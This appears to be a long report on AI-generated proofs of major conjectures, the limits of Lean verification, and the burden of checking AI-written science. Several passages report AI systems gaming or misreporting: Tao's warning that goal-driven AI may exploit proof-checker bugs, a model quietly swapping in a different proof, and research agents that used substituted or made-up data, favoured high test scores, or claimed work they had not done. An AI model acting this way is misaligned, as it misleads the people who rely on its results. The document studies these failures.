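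The second was a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the standard computer science task of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once. It states that, for some fixed positive number c, every method takes time that grows at least as fast as 2^(cn) in the hardest cases. If it is false, then for every positive c, however small, some method is faster than that on large problems. The task could still be hard, but many results about the limits of algorithms assume that the hypothesis is true.

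According to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI released the model's output for the first two proofs, so experts could begin to work out what the results meant. OpenAI did not publish the third proof, on Yang–Mills theory.

### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory is the framework physicists use to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics, with no simplifying approximations, and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

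OpenAI claimed to have proved only the existence part of the prize problem. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes the company's timetable. Its models produced a proof in ordinary mathematical language on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement, and OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October. It then gave the 1,147-page proof to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before letting anyone else see it. One member was Arthur Jaffe, Thurston's critic in the 1990s, who with Edward Witten had written the problem's official description.

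The advisory group of mathematicians called for immediate release, but the committee kept checking. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. A week later they said they were satisfied and published the code, about a million lines. They still held back the long manuscript, which they did "not claim to fully understand", as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reported. On 25 November, after much criticism, they released everything they had and marked the remaining items as unassessed.

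In the statement accompanying this last release, Douglas and colleagues defended the delay by citing what they had found. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work behind the construction. The members compared their delay to the few days that the preprint server arXiv holds a submission for moderation. They conceded that the physics community, not the group applying the policy, should decide how long such delays last.

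The comparison with a preprint server is unconvincing because, as a commenter on *The Shepherds Release the Flock* pointed out, moderators do not publish a paper's title and abstract while withholding the paper. OpenAI announced its result on 26 October, and for two weeks nobody outside the committee could test it. Within hours of the Lean code's release, other groups were using AI agents to write their own explanations of the proof, which left little reason to keep the original secret.

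How much the proof establishes is still in dispute. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that it shows only "weak existence", which the official problem statement excludes. A proof of this kind shows that some theories in a sequence of approximations must approach a limit, but it doesn't show enough about the limit's properties. The same blog also criticizes OpenAI's larger claim to have constructed a completion of the Standard Model, physicists' theory of the known particles. The theory in the released material has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their mass.

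Witten was more positive, telling Mint that the proof was a "very important milestone", although he doubted that it would change how physicists work. The proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s. Witten saw no obvious obstacle in Balaban's programme apart from its complexity, and thought that ten Balabans would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, the model mainly completed a known but very complicated plan. Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the mass gap, and guesses that a proof of it is still far off.

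### The Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which assigns a number to each point of a plane. It says that the points where the function equals zero all lie on one vertical line, apart from a well-understood set at the negative even numbers.

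The positions of these points determine how much the true count of prime numbers can differ from the standard estimate. If the hypothesis holds, the error in the count of primes up to x is never much larger than the square root of x. Many published theorems assume the hypothesis, and few mathematicians doubted it.

Alpöge and Claude adapted an argument that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a simpler, related problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a zero repeated many times at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repetitions, so if it has a zero repeated M times at each of N solutions, then N is at most D/M. Mathematicians use derivatives to make the zeros repeat. Whole numbers have no derivatives, so the method cannot be applied to them directly.

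Alpöge chose the approach. He had found a "toy setting", a simplified version of the problem in which two quite different ideas worked together, and he steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem. A chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another, took the place of repeated zeros. Claude suggested how long the chain should be, which was √X steps for a weighted count of primes up to X. Alpöge expected this length to astonish his fellow mathematicians, according to the extracts from his note quoted by thezvi in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

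This took much more human guidance than the October results. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) says the work took about six weeks, and IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the note's timeline of mathematical steps runs through October to 16 November. Near the end, however, Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge, who admitted in a footnote that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reported that his description of those parts relied on a machine-written summary and, he warned, "might make zero sense".

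Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, but no paper. The organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The note also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. A few days later, Alpöge said the 250,000 pages had been a joke and apologised for the confusion. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he had not wanted to attach a "slop writeup" to such a problem and did not think he could produce anything readable. He conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage" and expected much of it to turn out to be unnecessary.

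He was soon proved right about the code. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reported that on 25 November Luke Sernau and other colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. The shorter one is less than half a per cent of the original's 17 million lines, so the original length was a poor guide to how much mathematics the proof requires.

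Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford University, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago, who tells his own students that understanding is the goal, defended Alpöge and wrote, "Now the work on RH can begin." According to Hindustan Times, Calegari borrowed the mathematician Daniel Litt's image of a library that holds every possible book. In his view, Alpöge had found the volume containing the proof and taken it off the shelf, and had never claimed to have written it in the usual sense.

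Mathematicians traditionally expect an author to vouch for a proof and answer questions about it. Checking the proof in Lean replaces much of the vouching, so Alpöge's limited understanding is not a strong reason to doubt the result. But it doesn't replace an author who can explain the proof, and Conrad has a point here, because other people must now do work that an author would normally have finished before publishing. Still, Alpöge was open about what he didn't know and has promised to write the argument up properly. Keeping the code private until then would have delayed the shorter versions and everyone else's attempts to understand the proof.

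Maynard was both pleased and disappointed. He told the New York Times he was 98 or 99 per cent certain the proof was correct, but said "we really wanted to know why it was true". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that the Clay institute had not decided whether to award the prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had drawn up the prize rules in a "pre-AI era".

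By coincidence, a human proof of the same hypothesis appeared on the same day. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted, a year earlier than planned, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo had said that the draft was far from ready. A mathematician can understand his own argument well and still be wrong about whether it works. This is one reason to accept a formal check from an author who understands the argument less well.

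Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on 20 November, in which they claim that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. One step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released, so nobody could fully check it. Torres reports that Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, ranked that day's announcements by how easily a person could read them. He placed a proof about a simpler set of fluid equations first, the incomplete Navier–Stokes paper second, and the Riemann proof last.

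### Proofs from volunteers' agents

Finding new proofs no longer requires a laboratory's unreleased model. On 26 November an 18-year-old engineering student in France launched Left to Solve, a website where anyone can assign a commercial AI agent to an open problem. Four days later the site reported 2,616 solutions, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*. Lean checks each submission, but some of the valid proofs are for problems that were translated into Lean incorrectly, and the site lists these separately. Many of the problems come from an online encyclopedia of number sequences and are much less important than those in the table.

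## What a formal proof check guarantees

Nobody had followed the Navier–Stokes or Riemann proofs in full, but few mathematicians doubted them because Lean had accepted the code. Leonardo de Moura wrote the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 as a tool for proving that software works as intended. A Lean check can make people almost certain that one precisely worded statement is true. They can still easily misjudge what the statement means, or wrongly assume that the check also covers a paper published alongside the code.

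Mathematicians wanted such checks before AI could write proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. After four years of work, a panel of twelve referees was only "99 per cent" sure of the proof, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*. In 2003 Hales started a project to check the whole proof by computer, which finished in 2014.

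AI has made checking proofs more urgent. In Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'*, Terence Tao said that a terrible mathematician would usually be a terrible mathematical writer too, so bad writing warned readers to be careful, but "AI has broken that signal". He proposed making AI systems write their proofs in a language that a computer can check.

### From statement to kernel

To use Lean, an author first defines the objects in the theorem or takes their definitions from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. The author then states the theorem in Lean's language and usually writes the proof as a series of commands, such as simplifying an expression or splitting the problem into cases. A large program called the elaborator turns these commands into a proof term, which spells out the whole argument using a few basic rules. A much smaller program, the kernel, checks every inference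 in the proof term.

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type, much as other programming languages treat 7 as an object of the type "whole number". Take the claim that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair made up of a proof of P followed by a proof of Q. A proof of the claim is a function that takes any such pair and swaps its two parts. The kernel checks that the new pair has a proof of Q first and a proof of P second. If the author had forgotten to swap them, the first part would be a proof of P instead of Q, and the kernel would reject the proof. The Riemann code works in the same way, but with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas that build on one another.

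The kernel's result does not depend on where the proof term came from, so nobody has to trust the elaborator or the AI that wrote the commands. Xataka compares the kernel to an auditor who can tell whether a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business.

Every proof also needs axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean's three standard axioms let a user treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, merge objects that count as equivalent, and choose an element from any non-empty collection. An author can add more axioms, including the theorem that needs proving, or write "sorry", a placeholder that lets an unfinished proof compile with a warning. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and that list reveals both added axioms and any use of "sorry".

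The kernel is software too, so it can contain bugs. Programmers have therefore written other kernels in several programming languages. Lean can export a proof term to a file, and each of these kernels can check it separately. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be present in another.

### True statements that mislead

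No kernel can test whether a formal statement means what its author had in mind. In Lean, subtracting one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) from another has to give a natural number, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. Lean therefore accepts a proof that there are two different natural numbers a and b with a − b = 0, using a = 2 and b = 3. Every step is valid, but a reader who takes the minus sign in the usual sense will think the statement is false. An author who meant ordinary subtraction should have used the integers, where 2 − 3 = −1 and the statement has no proof.

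Assumptions can cause the same trouble. Suppose an author wants to prove something about every natural number n below 10, but types "n < 0" instead of "n < 10". No natural number is below 0, so no n can meet the assumption and violate the conclusion, and Lean will accept a proof that every such n is both even and odd. The mistake is easy to spot in a single line, but in research code the conflicting assumptions may be spread over dozens of definitions. The first test theorem for the Yang–Mills proof and the mistranslated problems on Left to Solve had faults of this general kind.

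### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading figure in formalised mathematics, published four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by an AI:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
- Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

According to Torres, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for the last two on many of OpenAI's October results.

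Code that compiles may not prove the theorem it appears to prove, because the file can redefine a term used in the statement. An author who redefined the zeta function as a constant, for example, could give a short proof of something that looked like the Riemann Hypothesis. Comparator, a tool that the organisation behind Lean launched in June, guards against this by comparing the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. It also exports the proof and checks it again in an isolated environment.

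Kernel bugs are a concern. Patrick Hulin found one in July with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). It could make the kernel accept any theorem, but only if a malicious program was running alongside it, and it did not affect Comparator. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a more worrying example, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Kumar's code contained no "sorry", but it relied on an error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. According to de Moura's account, excerpted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, another programmer reduced the trick to a short proof of a contradiction three days later, and the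 developers released a fix within an hour of his report.

Comparator did not protect against Kumar's bug. The independent kernel nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both that bug and an unrelated flaw in nanoda, as the notes for Lean acknowledge. Checking a proof with several kernels therefore protects better against accidents than against a proof built to fool them all. This matters for AI-generated proofs because, as Tao told Live Science, AI systems with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to achieve it. A system whose only goal is to get a proof accepted by Lean could exploit a bug without anyone intending it.

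The display on a user's screen is less reliable still. In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, showed a tiny fake proof of the theorem with Lean's blue ticks beside it. A bug outside the kernel caused this and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The claim on Lean's website that its kernel "guarantees absolute correctness" is therefore too strong, although these episodes also show that people look for bugs and fix them quickly.

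### Certifying the Riemann proof

The organisations that maintain Lean and Mathlib had an advantage when they tested Alpöge's code, because he had not written the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described Mathlib's version. That version excludes the familiar zeros at the negative even numbers and also the point 1, where the zeta function is undefined but Lean assigns it a value, as it does for 2 − 3 in the natural numbers.

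Members of the Lean community read these definitions by hand and agreed that they express the classical hypothesis. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports some indirect evidence as well. Volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a statement about the sum of a number's divisors that is equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis but involves no complex numbers or zeta function. This derivation would probably have failed if the formal statement had been much weaker than the classical hypothesis.

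Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University compiled the code, as did dozens of others. Every file compiled without errors. Sutherland's records also show that the copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one. A second build, cut off from the network and the rest of the machine, produced exactly the same exported proof as the first.

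Two separate tools, Comparator and a function of the checker con-leche, confirmed that the theorem in the code was Mathlib's Riemann Hypothesis and not a redefined version. The main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms, and a text search found no "sorry".

To rule out a kernel bug, the checkers ran the proof through Lean's own kernel and four others, including nanoda, con-leche and con-ron. The last two have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), though this assumes that the computer runs them exactly as written. The checkers worked from an exported file that could not run code, so a malicious program in the original files could not interfere.

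On the afternoon of 21 November, the two organisations announced that they had "full confidence" in the proof and certified both the proof and the statement. Some long tests had still not finished on the morning of 22 November, including the kernel stage of the official Comparator test, which Buzzard had said he was waiting for. This is a small reason for caution, since every completed check had passed and five kernels had accepted the proof. Sutherland told Scientific American that the chance of anything "fishy" was "approximately zero".

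The certificate covers less than some headlines implied. Alpöge had also announced a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a name mathematicians often use for a claim about a very broad class of functions. Maier points out that the code proves it only for Dirichlet L-functions, which govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The Clay institute also has a different standard, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) noted that the institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November.

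### Two versions of the Navier–Stokes proof

Unlike the Riemann release, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes release included a paper as well as code. The Lean check verified only the code, though a reader could easily assume it had verified the paper too. On 6 October, the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, by comparing passages from the two, that the code and the paper differ in places, both in what they prove and in how they prove it.

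In autoformalisation, an AI translates ordinary mathematical text into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. People often confuse two versions of this task. In the easier one, the AI starts with a correct formal statement and uses a written proof as a guide to finding any formal proof that Lean accepts. In the harder one, it must translate the text itself, preserving every definition, lemma and argument. An AI doing only the easier task can keep revising its code until Lean accepts it, with no penalty for abandoning the original argument. If that argument is wrong, the AI has to abandon at least part of it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

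Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might conclude that the faulty proof was sound.

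The clearest mismatch between the Navier–Stokes paper and the Lean code is in Lemma 8.6. The lemma states that any smooth function F of two variables that repeats in both directions and averages zero is the rate of change, in a certain fixed direction, of another function. Equation (8.19) bounds that other function and its derivatives up to order m by a constant times the largest derivative of F up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

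The extra derivative comes from how the Lean code adds up waves. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k that has two whole-number components. Solving for the new function can enlarge a wave by a factor of about 1 + |k|, where |k| is the size of the frequency, and taking m derivatives can enlarge it by about (1 + |k|)^m. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the waves in F shrink at least as fast as (1 + |k|)^−(m+4). Multiplying the three factors gives (1 + |k|)^−3. The number of frequencies of size about r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r^−3, or 1/r², which is finite. The Lean code uses (1 + |k|)^−4 instead of (1 + |k|)^−3, so it needs one more derivative.

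The paper's version of this step looks sound, and the mismatch does not suggest that the lemma is false. But the Lean theorem makes a stronger assumption about F, so it does not establish the paper's bound. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger difference at equation (10.19), which helps show that the fluid's velocity is uniquely determined. There the paper bounds the effect of pressure using the velocity alone and cites a known theorem for a key step. The Lean code uses a simpler theorem instead. The resulting bound also involves how sharply the velocity varies in space, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

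These differences leave the written paper unverified. Lean may have established that a forced fluid can blow up, but the paper could still contain a false lemma or a bad argument. The Lean certificate would not protect a mathematician who used that lemma in another problem. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they want it to undergo the same peer review as any other. Hindustan Times reported that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, de Moura said that members of the Lean community had also run the code successfully through checkers they had built themselves.

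OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs. That is plausible, and the code's description refers only to "formalizations of the results" in the paper, which does not clearly commit OpenAI to following the paper's arguments. But it means Lean checked a different proof from the one OpenAI offered people to read. Buzzard told a meeting at the Royal Society in London that the AI laboratories were doing only one part of the job.

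OpenAI's earlier counterexample to Erdős's conjecture did not depend on a translation in this way. Outside mathematicians had already vouched for the written proof when Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced in June that he had guided ChatGPT to produce a complete Lean version. According to an extract on skybrian-links, Buzzard looked through the code, which he described as sometimes horrible, and soon realised that it contained a proof.

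### Can translation become reliable?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. In one of their examples, the task is to find the smallest natural number n for which the equation x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. No such n exists, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But a standard Lean function for finding the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty. A translation that uses it will compile, and any later theorem about "the smallest n" will really be about 0. For more complicated equations, no general method can decide whether such an n exists, so no translator can always determine whether the original text makes sense.

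This result concerns the hardest imaginable cases, so it does not show how often an AI will mistranslate an ordinary research paper, or rule out a cautious system that declines to translate when unsure. Practical experience gives a better idea of the current problem. In spring 2026 Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of verified Lean code. Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta claimed that 56 per cent of the target statements had formal versions, and could not find a formal version without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

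AI can still help people find such errors. When Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra about the two suspect passages in the Navier–Stokes proof, it identified each mismatch in a little over three minutes. They then had to confirm the mismatches by reading the paper and the code closely, which they describe as delicate and very time-consuming. For a proof as long as the Riemann code, this comparison would be a huge job, and it could not start until someone had written a paper.

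### A certificate without new ideas

A faithful translation of a correct proof may still teach mathematicians very little. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked the Lean community to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's because he still had doubts about it. According to slides from Lean (2026), a team led by Johan Commelin verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. In that case Scholze and Clausen could still explain the ideas in the original proof.

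A formal proof check sometimes adds little to mathematical knowledge, as happened with Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Buzzard was leading a five-year project to write a proof of it in Lean when dozens of Claude agents finished one in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, and the final proof used 29,500 of them. Buzzard compiled the code himself and ran the standard checks, but he said in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result.

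## The cost of checking results that no proof checker can settle

A formal proof contains everything a computer needs to check it. A report of an experiment describes work done elsewhere, so a reader can follow every line and still have to take much of it on trust. Checking the measurements may require repeating the experiment. Someone also has to judge whether the method could answer the question, and experts can disagree about that even when they accept every number.

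Readers also need to know what the researchers tried and dropped. Suppose a scientist tests 20 useless treatments under the common standard that gives each a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the paper describes only a treatment that appeared to work, its conclusion can be wrong even if its data and calculations are accurate. AI agents make this problem worse because they can run many more trials than a person.

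### Hours and errors

Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to check one manuscript and works 1,800 hours a year. Checking the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 would then take one person 28,880 hours, or about 16 years. Alternatively, 722 specialists could each check one paper in a week, but each would need expertise in that paper's subject and would lose a week of their own research. Lean reduced the work for the results that OpenAI had formalised. It could not do the same for 722 biology papers, some of which would need a laboratory to check.

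The other calculation concerns the errors that reviewers miss. Suppose 900 of 1,000 AI-generated results are right, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of the errors but reject 5 per cent of the correct results. They accept 855 correct results and 20 wrong ones, so about 2.3 per cent of the accepted results are wrong.

That may be tolerable for a single result, but scientists build on one another's work. If errors occur independently, the chance that all ten accepted results behind an argument are correct is (855/875)¹⁰, or about 79 per cent. If one system makes the same mistake in many results, fewer arguments will contain an error, but an affected argument may contain several.

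The error rate also depends on how much time reviewers have. If overwork lowers the share of errors they catch from 80 to 50 per cent, about 5.5 per cent of accepted results are wrong, and the argument that relies on ten results has a 43 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

### Peer review under strain

Jedlička cites Stanford University's AI Index, which counted about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. The count does not measure how many of those papers AI systems wrote. Jeannot argues that no community of human reviewers could evaluate ten times the current number of publications, and he fears a closed loop in which AI systems write, review and cite the papers. He gives no measurements of reviewers' workload.

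The evidence is better on how reliable peer review was before this growth. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In each, the organisers sent the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. NeurIPS also tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line.

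Reviewers at such conferences judge importance as well as correctness, so these figures cannot replace the 80 per cent in the calculation, but they do mean that one acceptance is weak evidence. It is weaker still for AI-generated papers, because a developer can easily submit many and report only the successes. The AI-written paper that passed peer review at a workshop was one of three submitted by the team behind The AI Scientist v2, an automated research system.

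### Grading by the original researchers

Kirgis and colleagues wanted AI agents' papers to be reviewed by people who had already spent months on the same question. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables has already seen. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional credits for experiments, and access to the open web. The original authors then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

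The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, fixed faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. The authors still gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. In the project on tables, the agent tested a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, found its choice of experiments bizarre and its writing so hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done.

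Kirgis and colleagues read the logs for both papers and found no sign that the main agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agents caught every case. A reviewer looking for invented numbers would have found little wrong. The serious faults were errors of judgement, such as relying on hand-picked examples and giving up good ideas after small tests.

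The researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures. Still, the sample is only two projects, because this kind of grading takes an expert days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the core research team includes known sceptics of runaway AI progress. Newer models may do better.

### Auditing an AI scientist's claims

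Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research objective and works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Each statement in its reports cites either a published paper or the code behind it.

The company's team took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them without seeing the evidence that Kosmos had cited. The scientists judged 79.4 per cent of the statements accurate. They could reproduce 85.5 per cent of those based on data analysis and found support for 82.1 per cent of those based on the literature. Only 57.9 per cent of the statements that interpreted the results were accurate. That figure is imprecise because, judging from the percentages, it apparently rests on just 19 statements, 11 of them accurate. It is still worrying, because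 readers depend most on the interpretation to understand a finding.

If the earlier calculation uses 79.4 per cent instead of 90 per cent, about 5.2 per cent of accepted results are wrong, and an argument that rests on ten of them has a 41 per cent chance of containing an error. If it uses 57.9 per cent, that chance rises to about 76 per cent.

The citations make a claim easier to trace, but someone still has to check it. A typical discovery in a Kosmos report contains 25 claims and draws on eight or nine agent runs. Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs two hours for one data analysis. If all the runs behind a discovery were data analyses, repeating them would take 16 to 18 hours, and a report contains three or four discoveries. The team concedes that no automated method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

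Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) carried out such a check in *When AI Does Science*, an outside audit of three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation. They compared the genes that Kosmos had chosen with genes picked at random. One hypothesis was that the activity of certain DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell's p53 system, which responds to DNA damage, will react. Only four cell lines had complete data, and about 76 per cent of random five-gene sets gave a correlation at least as strong as Kosmos's set did, so Nusrat and Nusrat rejected the hypothesis.

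They judged another hypothesis uncertain. Kosmos had proposed a set of 12 genes for predicting whether prostate cancer would return after treatment. The set ranked patients better than about 98 per cent of random gene sets did, but 37 per cent of random sets showed an equally large difference in risk.

The remaining hypothesis named two genes that might predict how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. One predicted the response no better than chance. The other, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 with the response across 16 cell lines, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat considered CDO1 well supported.

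That verdict depends on how Kosmos found the gene. If Kosmos chose CDO1 before looking at these data, the correlation is impressive. If it searched the data for a gene that fitted, dozens of others fitted at least as well, and one of them could easily have done so by luck. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same datasets as Kosmos, so their test cannot settle the matter, but a test on new cell lines could.

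### Faults that a finished paper can hide

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for hidden faults in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes so that the systems could not have seen it in training, then gave some test examples wrong answers. If 30 per cent of the answers are wrong, even a perfect method should score only about 70 per cent. A much higher score suggests the system used the test answers.

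Neither system peeked, but both sometimes replaced the data they had received with a smaller sample or with made-up data, and they did not always report this in their papers. In one run, Agent Laboratory scored 71 per cent, above the ceiling of 70, because it had used only part of the data.

Both systems were also biased in choosing which experiments to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate projects and reversed their test scores, so that the project with the best training results had the worst test score. The selection step systematically favoured high test scores, even when the other results were weak. This resembles a scientist who tries 20 useless treatments and reports the one that seemed to work.

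The AI Scientist v2 also chose easy tests more often when Luo and colleagues showed it the best existing score on each test. With the scores, 47.1 per cent of its choices came from the easiest of five levels, compared with 18 per cent without them. Agent Laboratory usually chose the first four tests on the list.

Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to find such faults. It was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the finished paper, which is about chance, and 74 per cent of the time when also given the logs and code. They recommend that journals require the logs and code for AI-generated research. Their experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current systems.

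More recent agents still misreport their own work. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up studies and listed the conditions a good paper must meet. Nine agents each wrote 15 papers. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

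In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers by hand. About four-fifths of the unsupported numbers came from the wrong experiment, measure or run in the agent's files, rather than being invented. A simple search of the files for each number missed 87 to 95 per cent of these errors.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the text around a number with its possible sources. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only 23 per cent of the claims, and most of the others were supported too, so a person still has to examine them.

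Better records can reduce this work. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) reports that 7.2 per cent of claim records from a system called XCIENTIST could not initially be verified, against 41.8 to 58.6 per cent for competing systems. XCIENTIST's developers ran this comparison themselves, so it needs independent confirmation. When they searched more widely for evidence on 172 unverified records from the competing systems, they found support for 113, judged that 34 had drifted from the evidence, and could not settle 25.

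### AI reviewers and automated replication

AI reviewers could take over part of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, because they tended to miss different ones. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. A reviewer who sees only the paper has the same difficulty noticing experiments that the researchers ran but didn't report.

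AI reviewers can catch errors that a close reading of the paper would reveal. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They credited one AI reviewer with noticing that an abstract said no protective layer was used, while a figure caption described one. Another noticed numbers in the wrong order, which had produced a physiologically impossible value.

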